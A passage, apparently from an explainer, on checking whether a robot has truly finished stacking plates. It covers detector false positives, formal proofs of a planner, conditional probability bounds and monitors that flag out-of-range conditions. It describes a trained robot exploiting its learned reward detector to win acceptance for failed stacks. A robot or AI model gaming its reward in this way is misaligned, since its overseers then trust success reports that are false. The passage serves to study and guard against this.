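With a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance is still 63%. If the detector's output is also the robot's reward, training makes the accepted arrangement more common. The share of failures among accepted attempts can then rise far above the 16% in the table, even though the detector is unchanged. Its accuracy before training therefore overstates its reliability afterwards.

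Actual attempts are seldom independent, so the chance of a false positive depends on how the robot searches. If all 100 attempts leave the plates in nearly the same wrong arrangement, the detector will probably reject them all, and the chance is closer to 2%. If the robot uses the detector's responses to choose more promising arrangements, the chance may exceed 87%.

The tester therefore has to repeat the test after training, using evidence that doesn't come from the detector. *SOLE-R1* scores trained policies with success signals from the environment that neither the policy nor the reward model receives, typically over 20 attempts per evaluation in simulation and ten on real robots. Like BEHAVIOR, it counts an attempt as successful if the condition holds at any moment. A kitchen test should instead check the stack at the end of the attempt and again some time later. If the new test reveals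 false positives, an engineer can add them to the detector's training data. The robot may then find others, so the revised detector needs another test.

### What a formal proof leaves open

An engineer may be able to prove that the planning program reports "done" only when it has received all 11 facts that describe a finished stack. The proof covers every possible input to the planner, which no finite number of tests could do. But it doesn't show that the facts supplied by the camera network are true. If the network outputs On(plate4, plate3) while plate4 is leaning on the wall, the planner can report "done" even though the stack is unfinished, and the proof still holds.

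Quigley and Maynard identify the same limit in model-theoretic semantics, the branch of logic that gives symbols meaning by assigning them to objects in a mathematical structure. Its rules for combining meanings work, but only because a logician has stipulated the assignments.

Engineers can't simply extend the planner's proof to the camera network. They would need a formula that defines which arrays of pixels show one plate resting on another, and if they had one, they could use it in place of the network. Even that formula couldn't establish that real plates were in front of the camera, because a poster of plates could produce the same pixels.

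Work on verified AI, which applies mathematical proof to systems with learned parts, offers narrower guarantees. For example, a program may be able to prove that changing the brightness of a given photograph of the cupboard, up to a certain limit, does not change the network's output. The proof does not show that the output is correct, so if it is wrong for the original photograph, it is wrong throughout that range.

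Another kind of guarantee is conditional. Suppose tests suggest that the network has at most a 0.1% probability of wrongly reporting any given one of the 11 facts as true. Then the probability of at least one such error is at most the sum, 1.1%, even if the errors are related. The planner's proof connects the facts to the report of "done", so the probability of a false "done" is also at most 1.1%, provided that the six names in the program refer to six different plates.

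That figure is uncertain. If the tester has 95% confidence in each of the 11 limits separately, the tester is guaranteed only 45% confidence that all of them hold. To raise that to 95%, the tester would need about 5,400 failing scenes per fact without an error, instead of 3,000, though one scene can test several facts at once.

A conditional guarantee also requires a way to detect when its conditions no longer hold. Engineers can add a monitor that compares the current lighting and camera position with the range in the tests, and returns "unknown" when either is outside that range. This would detect a failed lamp or a camera knocked sideways, but not a fork under the bottom plate unless someone had thought to measure for that.
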